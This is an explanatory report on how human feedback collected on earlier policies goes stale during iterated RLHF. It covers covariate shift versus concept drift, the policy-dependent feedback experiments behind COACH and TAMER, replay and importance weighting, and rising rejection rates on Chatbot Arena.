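# When human feedback given on earlier policies goes stale during training

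## What does it mean for human feedback to go stale?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise it, as with a helpful answer or a convincing backflip by a simulated robot. Training usually runs in rounds. People judge the current model's answers, developers update the model, and people judge the new answers. Developers store these judgments, called labels, and after a few rounds most of them are about earlier versions of the model.

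Old feedback can lose its value in two ways. The stored answers may no longer resemble the ones the model now gives, so their labels are less useful even if they are still correct. People may also judge the same answers differently today than they did when they labeled them. The word "stale" covers both cases, though they call for different responses. The developer needs labels on newer answers in the first case, while in the second some of the stored labels are now wrong.

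### How the loop runs

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set up the loop for Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices. The policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or answers, then learned to behave in ways that this network scored highly. For a language model, one round looks like this:

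1. The policy answers a set of prompts, typically giving two answers to each.
2. People read the answers and record which one they prefer.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It gives each answer a number, higher for answers of the kind people tend to choose.
4. They optimise the policy to earn high numbers from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.
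5. The updated policy answers more prompts, and people judge those answers in turn.

Iterated RLHF repeats the loop with new feedback on the latest policy. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the usual reason for this. A reward model is least reliable on very good answers because it has seen few of them, and a better policy supplies more. The Anthropic team tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One held only early data, while the other mixed early data with comparisons of answers from improved policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Since the datasets were the same size, the gain came from which answers people had judged.

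Large developers now run many rounds of feedback and training. Meta collected preferences weekly for *Llama 2* (2023) and trained five successive versions on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of the chatbots in its social apps, covers 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025.

The usual formula for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives two answers the numbers r1 and r2, then

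P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*).

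Some feedback consists of absolute ratings, which judge one answer on a scale or against a threshold, for example through a thumbs-up button. Ratings go stale differently from rankings. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data.

### Two factors in the data

The data of round t follow a joint distribution over prompts, answers and labels, and that distribution splits into two factors:

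P_t(prompt, answers) × P_t(label given prompt and answers).

The first factor describes what raters get to see. The second describes what they make of it.

The first factor changes in every round by design, since a new policy writes the answers, and the change can be large. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's training runs in which answers were on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the initial one. Prompts change as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes giving annotators more complex prompts as the model improved.

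If only the first factor changes, the result is covariate shift. Raters judge different answers, but they would still give any particular answer the same label. If the second factor changes, the result is concept drift, and raters would now give the same answer a different label.

Suppose raters mark a chatbot's answers as acceptable or not. In round 1, the policy gives brief answers 80% of the time and detailed ones 20% of the time. Raters accept half of the brief answers and 90% of the detailed ones, so overall they accept 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%. By round 2, training has changed the mix to 20% brief and 80% detailed. If raters judge as before, they accept 82%. This change in the mix of answers is covariate shift, and every label from round 1 is still valid. If the raters have also become stricter, and now accept 10% of brief answers and 70% of detailed ones, there is concept drift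 as well.

| Share of answers accepted | Round 1 answers (80% brief) | Round 2 answers (20% brief) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 standard (50% of brief, 90% of detailed) | 58% | 82% |
| Round 2 standard (10% of brief, 70% of detailed) | 22% | 58% |

When both changes happen together, the acceptance rate ends at 58%, where it began, so a developer who watches only that rate would miss them. But out of 1,000 answers from round 1, raters accepted 580 and would accept only 220 now, so at least 360 of the stored labels no longer match their judgments. A reward model fitted to 1,000 labels from each round would estimate that raters accept 42% of brief answers, when they now accept 10%.

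The vocabulary comes from research on data streams, which uses it inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, so a new mix of answers would qualify by itself. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, reserves the term for a change in the second factor, whether or not the first also changes. Only this strict sense distinguishes an irrelevant label from a wrong one, so this report uses it from here on. The stricter raters in the example are a standard case of concept drift in this sense. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a moved threshold for what counts as positive as an instance of "concept shift", another name for it.

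### Covariate shift does damage by itself

Old feedback can cause trouble even when its labels are still correct. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers from a new policy, which is why the team gathered fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows mathematically that the problem arises even if the human reward function never changes. A reward model fitted to the first policy's answers stops being the best approximation once the policy has changed, and training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on those earlier answers.

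So poor predictions on new labels are weak evidence that raters' standards have changed. Anthropic's final preference model, trained on data from every stage, correctly predicted 74% of people's choices between answers from early models, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from later RLHF policies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the drop to good answers being harder to tell apart, which can happen even if raters' standards stay the same.

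Meta's chatbot data show a steeper fall, followed by a recovery. A reward model fitted to comparisons collected up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. A later reward model, fitted to all comparisons up to December, scored between 73% and 76% on all four. *CharacterFlywheel* interprets this as a sign that the batches are compatible and credits consistent annotation guidelines. That inference is reasonable, but the batches could still conflict. If the newer answers look different from the older ones, a reward model can learn a lenient standard for the older answers and a strict one for the newer answers without losing accuracy.

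### What can change the verdict on the same answer

A label depends on more than the prompt and the answers. It also depends on who is judging, under which instructions, and after what experience. Call all of this the context. The second factor is then an average over contexts:

P_t(label given prompt and answers) = sum over contexts of P_t(context) × P(label given prompt, answers and context).

Concept drift can therefore occur without any rater changing their mind. Suppose half the raters are lenient and accept 80% of some kind of answer, while the other half are strict and accept 40%, so the overall acceptance rate is 60%. If the share of strict raters rises to three quarters, the overall rate falls to 50%, even though each rater judges as before.

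A different pool of raters is one of four likely causes. Another is that people expect more as they see the policy improve. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes evaluators who may reward an agent for exploring early in training and penalise the same behaviour later. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data from a public comparison site, where visitors rejected both answers from unchanged models more and more often.

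Raters also learn the task. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) raises the risk of "labeler drift" as existing labellers gain practice and new ones join. As a safeguard, the team included comparisons between a fixed baseline model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches. The rate at which labellers preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant. Concept drift is therefore something to check for in each project, and some projects may have very little of it.

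New annotation guidelines are the most visible cause of stale feedback, since the developers write them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelling instructions changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer that is useful but partly false could therefore win a comparison under the first rule and lose it under the second. Meta's chatbot team emphasised consistency but still adjusted its guidelines after version 12 began to overuse emojis. The effect is easiest to see outside RLHF, where labels are simple. In *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of annotated medical texts, annotators at first left the word "brain" unmarked, but under the final guideline it is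 marked as an anatomical location.

Whether an old comparison stays valid depends on how raters' standards change. If a stricter rater lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount, the difference between two answers' rewards, r1 − r2, stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences from that difference alone, so old comparisons remain valid, but old pass-or-fail ratings do not. A change in priorities, like the one in the InstructGPT project, raises the rewards of some answers and lowers those of others, which can reverse a comparison.

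Not every reversal is drift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where the same person gave different scores to identical content. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The study classifies 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no settled opinion to report. Someone who answers almost at random will contradict their earlier label without any change in standards. Drift is a change in the probabilities of the labels, so a single changed label cannot establish it.

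Different causes of staleness have different remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift and distribution shift as separate sources of error in preference data. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift, and repeated data collection and adversarial prompts for distribution shift.

### Stale rollouts are a separate problem

Engineers also use "stale" to describe an answer, or "rollout", generated by an earlier version of the policy. To save time, many training systems generate answers on some machines while they update the policy on others, so the policy may be several updates ahead by the time an answer reaches the training step. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this lag in policy versions and divides it into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while the finished answer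 waits. The sample is old, but its score comes from the reward function in current use, such as a reward model or an automatic check of a mathematical result.

Researchers have studied how much lag training can tolerate when rollouts are stale. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that older samples generally lowered the quality of the trained model, but Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) used a modified algorithm to train on samples at least 256 updates old without lowering performance on mathematics benchmarks. These results do not settle the question about human labels, because the experiments keep the reward function fixed, so concept drift cannot occur.

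Simulations of iterated RLHF can share this limit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters, and its standard does not rise as the policy improves.

### What a developer can do with old feedback

One way to handle old feedback is replay, which means training on it again along with the new feedback. Christiano and colleagues did this from the start, fitting their reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Another is reweighting, which keeps the old labels but changes how much each one counts. A developer can discount labels as they age, or use an importance weight, which is the probability of the old answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

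Relabelling keeps the old answers and has people or a model judge them again. Ji and Chen, for example, relabel pairs of behaviours by a vote among reward models, each fitted to a different person's feedback. Discarding keeps only a window of recent feedback, so it drops the older labels along with any information in them that is still useful. Lambert notes that teams who buy preference data in weekly deliveries expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, though he attributes this to poor quality during the start-up period, not to age.

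One project can combine these options. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training, each of which fitted the reward model to all the available preference data but ran DPO on only the latest batches. Recent batches were preferred for DPO because their answers were closer to those of the policy being trained, which is a concern about covariate shift.

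## Do people judge a learner against its own past behaviour?

One possible cause of concept drift is that people expect more of a policy as they watch it improve. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested for such an effect with a virtual dog. All participants rated the same step of the same route, but whether they tended to reward or punish it depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

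### The dog-training experiment

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant had to train a dog to cross a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. Participants saw examples of all three behaviours first. The instructions also told each participant that earlier training had already made their own dog bad, alright or good.

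After every step, the participant set a slider that offered scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, and praise and treats on the other. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to +50, with 0 for doing nothing. Training lasted three runs from the same starting square, and the dog followed a script whatever the feedback. In the first two runs, its behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third run, its behaviour was alright for every group, so the first step of that run differed only in the dog's history.

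| First two runs | Mean feedback on the shared step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog has improved) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (the dog has got worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The group whose dog had improved differed clearly from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ detectably from each other. It is less certain that the first group's feedback was positive on average. The researchers' one-sided test gave p < 0.05, but a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.09. At least half of the group gave +24 or more, but the mean was only +9.8, so some of the others must have punished the step.

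Neither the published paper nor the preprint gives the number of people in each group. The reported means, spreads and test statistics would fit groups of roughly 15 to 20.

Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but that may have been because the trainers got tired. Fatigue cannot explain this result, because all the participants had sat through the same number of runs. The finding also counts as concept drift in the strict sense, with the learner's history as part of the context.

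It is uncertain how far this result carries over to RLHF. It concerns one step in one tiny grid, and it comes from comparing different people, not from observing anyone change their mind. Participants knew how good their dog was supposed to be, whereas someone rating a chatbot may not know which version wrote an answer. Participants were also acting as trainers, and praising progress is a sensible way to teach. RLHF raters are usually asked to assess an answer, so they have less reason to reward improvement for its own sake.

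### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same situation. For an action a in a situation, or state, s,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is the total to expect if it follows the policy from the start. That makes V(s) an average of the Q values, weighted by the probability π(a|s) that the policy gives to each action:

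V(s) = sum over actions of π(a|s) × Q(s,a).

Under this formula, praise for an action fades as the learner adopts it. The action's probability approaches 1, so V(s) approaches the action's Q value, and the feedback, which is the difference between the two values, approaches zero.

Feedback can also change sign. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and these values stay fixed because the learner already behaves well in every other state.

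| What the policy does | V | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always takes the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action gets +5 when the learner's policy is poor and −5 when it is excellent, although its consequences are the same. A trainer who gives such feedback is consistent, because only the baseline changes, and it changes by the same amount for all three actions. Old comparisons would still hold, as they would with a uniformly stricter rater, at least if raters compare actions by these values and not by regret relative to a policy.

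The table also implies that praise and punishment go stale differently. If the Q values stay fixed while the policy improves, V can only rise, so the feedback an action deserves can only fall. Old punishment therefore still has the right sign, but an action that was praised earlier may now deserve punishment.

The advantage account does not fit the dog experiment perfectly. If a dog has always behaved in the alright way, its usual first step has an advantage of 0, yet this dog received the most negative feedback of the three. The account predicts the most negative feedback for the dog that got worse, but that dog's feedback was less negative on average than the unchanging dog's. This difference could be due to chance.

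### Praise fades but does not disappear

In a later study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested the prediction that praise falls to zero. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. The dog again followed a script, but in this one it improved over several "days" of training. Feedback ran from −1 for a shock to +1 for treats, with spoken praise at +0.5.

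In one version, with 41 participants, the dog performed perfectly from day 5 to day 11. Feedback on correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day. On day 12, after seven perfect days, it was still about +0.43, close to "Good dog!". Feedback fell similarly in a shorter version with 37 participants, to about +0.65 after two perfect days. If people gave pure advantage feedback, they would have almost stopped praising these steps. The decline fits the advantage account, but it could also be due to fatigue, because no comparison group trained a dog whose behaviour stayed the same.

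Participants also rated the dog's ability at the end of each day. Their ratings followed its true ability closely, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two versions. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. People can evidently track a learner's current level, which they would need to do to judge it against its own baseline.

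People may judge a step partly against the behaviour they want and partly against what the learner usually does, which would fit both studies better than the advantage alone. The detour would then always count as somewhat bad, but the improvement would outweigh this if the dog used to trample the green. A correct step would always count as somewhat good, so praise for it would shrink but level off above zero. If so, old ratings lose only part of their meaning, and ratings of mediocre behaviour are the most likely to change sign.

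People also differ in what they use feedback for, even when a learner has no history. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people rated isolated steps, each by a different dog. One cluster of 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged whether the square was allowed, so they rewarded a dog for walking along the path in the wrong direction. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, that instructions matter too. They describe a group of researchers who changed what a trainer's silence meant by telling trainers how the learner would interpret it. A developer might reduce the influence of a policy's history on ratings by giving raters a fixed standard, although none of these experiments tried that.

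### COACH: a human in place of the critic

If feedback is an advantage, an algorithm can learn from it directly. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced along with the dog experiment, replaces the critic with the trainer. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

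α × f × ∇log π(a|s),

where α sets the size of the step and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more probable. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

These updates improve the policy on average if the actions come from the current policy and the feedback equals Q(s,a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets the second condition because it equals Q(s,a) minus V(s). The trainer cannot see V(s) and has to estimate it by watching the learner.

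The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm applied feedback to the action taken six steps earlier. It also kept a fading record of previous actions, called an eligibility trace, so that feedback could affect actions further back. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit the method, so this demonstration doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

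This form of COACH stores no feedback. It uses each label once, to update the policy the trainer has just watched, so the label has almost no time to go stale.

### What happens when old praise returns

A developer might instead store the labels and replay them later. This can go wrong, as the example with three actions worth 0, 5 and 10 shows. Each action has one parameter, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that parameter.

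1. Early in training, the policy takes the worst action 96% of the time, the middle one 3% and the best one 1%. V is 0.25, so the middle action earns 4.75, or about +5. The update makes it more likely, which is an improvement at this stage.
2. Later the policy takes the best action 90% of the time, the middle one 9% and the worst one 1%. V has risen to 9.45, and a new label on the middle action would be −4.45.
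3. The developer replays the old +5 with α = 0.1. The probability of the middle action jumps from 9% to about 20%, while that of the best action drops from 90% to 79%.
4. V falls from 9.45 to about 8.9. The new label would have raised it to about 9.7.

The old label was accurate when the trainer gave it, and the trainer's goal has not changed. The label does harm because the algorithm treats +5 as "better than the learner's current behaviour", when the trainer meant that the action was better than the learner's behaviour at the time.

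### TAMER: one fixed scale for all feedback

An older algorithm, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (TAMER), is based on the opposite assumption. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trainer has a target policy in mind and rates each action by its value under that policy, so the rating should not depend on the learner's current policy. TAMER fits a function to all the feedback collected so far by minimising the squared gap between predicted and actual labels, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction. A reward model fitted to absolute ratings from every round of RLHF would work similarly.

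On this assumption, old labels stay valid. But if people's feedback depends on the policy, TAMER averages labels given against different baselines. In the example, suppose the early trainer gives the middle action one label of +5 and the best action one label of +10. Once the learner adopts the best action, praise for it shrinks to about +1. After four such labels, the average for the best action is (10 + 4) / 5 = 2.8, so TAMER would rank it below the middle action, which still has its old +5.

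MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of reversal on the robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first trained it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then trained it to drive forward with only the cylinder in view. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. That reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it pulled the predicted value of staying below that of moving. Under COACH, any positive reward would have strengthened the behaviour. The researchers designed this case to expose the flaw, so it proves that the reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it would.

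Their simulations, which ran each algorithm 99 times on an 8-by-5 grid with computer-generated feedback, give a better idea of the frequency. When the feedback was the exact advantage, COACH learned best. The median run of a simplified TAMER suddenly began to perform about as well as COACH after about 10 attempts at the task, but 29% of TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. When feedback depended only on the action and its result, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Neither algorithm is safer in general, since each does best with the kind of feedback it was designed for.

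### Does Deep COACH repair an old label?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to a neural network that controlled a Minecraft character from images. Their method, Deep COACH, stores feedback and replays it to learn more from each label. They accept that feedback depends on the policy, so replaying it after the policy has changed is a direct case of the stale feedback problem.

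Whenever the trainer gives +1 or −1, the algorithm stores up to ten of the steps that led to it, along with the probability the policy gave each action at the time. For every update, it picks 16 of these stored sequences at random, regardless of age. It multiplies each step's contribution by an importance weight whose denominator is the stored probability, then multiplies the sequence's total by the trainer's original +1 or −1.

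The importance weight corrects for how often the current policy would take the old action, but it leaves the label unchanged. In the example, the probability of the middle action rose from 3% to 9%, so the weight is 3 and the outdated praise counts three times as much. No importance weight could turn that praise into criticism, because a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative.

A complete batch of old labels is less dangerous than this single label would be alone. The early trainer would also have given about +10 to the best action and about 0 to the worst. If all three labels are in the store with the correct importance weights, the stronger praise for the best action outweighs the praise for the middle one. The outdated V is the same in all three labels and cancels out, so on average the policy still moves away from the middle action. The correction can work for the batch without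 restoring the meaning of any one label.

Deep COACH does not meet the conditions for this. It records only the sign of the feedback, so it would store the early trainer's feedback on both the middle and best actions as +1 and lose the difference between them. It also always takes the most probable action, so the store may hold no labels on the alternatives. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their weights requires random choices, but they gave these up because a trainer cannot easily judge a character that keeps switching between actions.

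The importance weights can also barely register a change that is obvious to the trainer. Deep COACH keeps the probabilities of the actions close together so that a few labels are enough to change which action is most likely. If an action's probability drops from 34% to 32%, another may overtake it, and the character's visible behaviour in that situation changes completely. The importance weight on the old action would be 0.94, close to the 1 it would be if the probability had not changed.

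The algorithm nevertheless learned both of its tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room, from fewer than 100 labels and 10 to 15 minutes of training. One reason may be that most of the early labels were negative, and if feedback reflects advantage, old punishments stay negative. Late in the patrol task, some replay updates made the character temporarily cut through the middle of the room. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a learned behaviour as it trains further. Outdated labels could have contributed, but the experiment cannot show whether they did, because it had no version without replay or without importance weights. The evidence is also limited to five runs of one task and three of the other, with two of the researchers as the only trainers.

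### What the convergence proofs cover

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked whether COACH would still work if trainers gave other kinds of feedback. They considered three:

- Reward feedback scores the immediate result of an action.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise.
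- Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current behaviour.

The original COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback because it ignores discounting, which counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. In one small example, going left leads to rewards of about 14 in total, most of them delayed, while going right gives 10 at once. Right is the better choice if later rewards count for little, but COACH weights all rewards equally and goes left. The researchers prove that their modified version, E-COACH, which adds the missing discount factor, converges under reward, policy and advantage feedback, though with reward feedback it may converge to a solution that is only locally optimal. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and struggled with advantage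 feedback.

This may reassure a developer who does not know how raters form their judgments, but the proofs assume that the feedback is consistent and arrives while the learner follows its current policy. For advantage feedback, the proof relies on a policy's advantages averaging to zero over its own actions, which stops later feedback from distorting the credit given to earlier actions. Replayed labels break this step. In the example with three actions, the early trainer's labels would average +9.2, not zero, over the improved policy's actions. Replay might still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

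## As AI models improve, do ratings or comparisons change their meaning?

When a trainer judges a learner against its own past behavior, the trainer's standard changes as the learner does. Standards can also change for other reasons, such as experience with better chatbots elsewhere. If raters become uniformly stricter, their old absolute ratings are outdated, but their old comparisons remain valid. How much this helps a developer depends on whether raters' standards do change uniformly.

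### Why a moving standard cancels

Suppose an answer x has quality q(x), and the rater's standard at time t is b_t. The rater's score for the answer is

s_t(x) = q(x) − b_t.

If the chance of a thumbs-up is sigmoid(q(x) − b_t), where q(x) is the answer's quality and b_t is the standard at time t, an answer of quality 2 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time under a standard of 1 but 27% of the time under a standard of 3.

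In a comparison, the rater holds two answers to the same standard, so

s_t(x1) − s_t(x2) = q(x1) − q(x2).

Rising standards don't change the Bradley-Terry prediction, because raters apply the same standard to both answers in a comparison and it cancels out. This holds even if standards rise faster for some prompts than for others. Raters may come to expect more of code than of poems, but both answers respond to the same prompt.

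A rater's standard does not cancel out if a developer builds a comparison from ratings given at different times. Suppose a rater scored answer A in March and answer B in June, and became stricter in between. The difference between the scores then partly reflects the stricter standard, which lowered B's score.

The argument also assumes that quality is a fixed number. In practice, raters weigh several qualities against each other, and the weights can change. Take two answers that a rater marks from 0 to 10 for accuracy and style:

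| | Accuracy | Style | Early score (40% accuracy, 60% style) | Later score (80% accuracy, 20% style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Answer B | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Answer B scores 1.8 higher than answer A at first, but 1.4 lower later. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the rater prefers B falls from 86% to 20%. The two answers tie when accuracy has a weight of 62.5%, so the comparison reverses when the weight crosses that point. Changing the weights can reverse a comparison only when each answer is better on a different count, because an answer that is better on both wins under any positive weights.

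Raters may also get better at telling answers apart, which increases every measured difference in quality by the same factor. Old comparisons would then understate the gap between two answers but still favour the better one.

### 1.26 million votes on unchanged models

On the public website Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for either answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether people's standards rise as models improve.

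The ballot mixes both kinds of label. Choosing one answer is a comparison, but "both are bad" is an absolute judgment. The researchers describe it with a threshold r, the quality that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. A voter who perceives the answers' qualities as q_a and q_b

- votes "both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r, and
- otherwise prefers the answer with the higher quality.

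If two answers have qualities of 5 and 7, a voter with a threshold of 6 chooses the second. A voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both, although the second is still better.

The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of fixed models, which were either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging or models with published weights. It compares each pair only with itself at other times, so the arrival of better models on the site cannot by itself produce a trend.

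| Votes on the same pair | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters chose "both are bad" more often over time for the same pairs of models. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. At 1.71 percentage points a month, about 100 of every 1,000 pairs of answers would move into that category within six months.

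When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The 95% interval for the total change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months. The cancellation argument predicts this stability, but the evidence for it comes only from 2024. During 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points. The share also pools all the pairs, so it could have stayed flat even if voters had come to value accuracy over style, with the stronger model gaining in some pairs and losing in others. The result does count against the idea that voters became careless, because carelessness would have pulled the share towards 50%.

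The models on the site improved greatly over these 15 months. A typical model from August 2024 would have an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so a developer who tracked only the rejection rate would have seen no progress.

### Did the voters change, or the prompts?

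Voters can reject an unchanged pair of models more often because their standards have risen or because they notice more flaws. Both are changes in the voters, and we can't tell from the votes which one occurred. Rejections may also rise because the answers got worse, for example if prompts became harder or the site changed how it ran the models.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these outside reasons could explain the rise. The monthly rise was 1.57 points after they controlled for features of the prompts and conversations, including language, length and difficulty. It was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single exchange. The site's programmers changed the voting page's code 56 times, but the rise also appeared between changes. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points, and all but one were statistically significant.

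Prompts remain the weakest point because the public data contain no text. The researchers calculated that, under a common assumption about how much hidden differences between prompts could matter, those differences would have to bias the trend 36 times as strongly as the measured ones to explain it away. Under a more cautious assumption, 2.7 times would be enough, and a bias of that size is harder to rule out.

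The way the site ran the models may also have contributed. The researchers checked 40 fixed models, and only eight kept a stable answer length over time. Among pairs of these eight, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, less than in the full data. The smaller rise could reflect the particular models and months involved, but part of the main trend may come from changes in the answers.

The same voters also became harsher. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error. The data identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

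Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Their first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject a given pair for each month later that they joined. If paid raters behave similarly, a developer cannot keep the standard fixed by retaining the same raters, or restore it by hiring new ones.

### Removing the shared part of the drift

Chen and colleagues also examined 18 fixed models with many votes. Rejections rose significantly on 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When the researchers subtracted from each model's trend the rise on pairs that did not include it, the average fell to 0.19 points a month.

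This correction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the voters caused the drift. It does show that most of the drift was shared across models, so ratings from different months can be put on one scale. An anchor set applies the same idea to fixed answers, which also rules out changes in the prompts as a cause.

It is unclear how closely the Arena results apply to RLHF. The voters were volunteers from the public and had no annotation guidelines. The study also measures change over calendar time, not over the training of one policy. The average quality of the site's models rose almost linearly, so the data cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything else that changed over those months. A paid rater who sees one policy improve over a few weeks might adapt faster or hardly at all.

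### Why standards might follow quality

Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, offers an explanation. People judge each new thing against a reference level formed from what they have experienced before, and the reference rises as their experiences get better. A simple version moves the standard a small fraction k of the way towards each new answer:

new standard = old standard + k × (quality of the answer − old standard).

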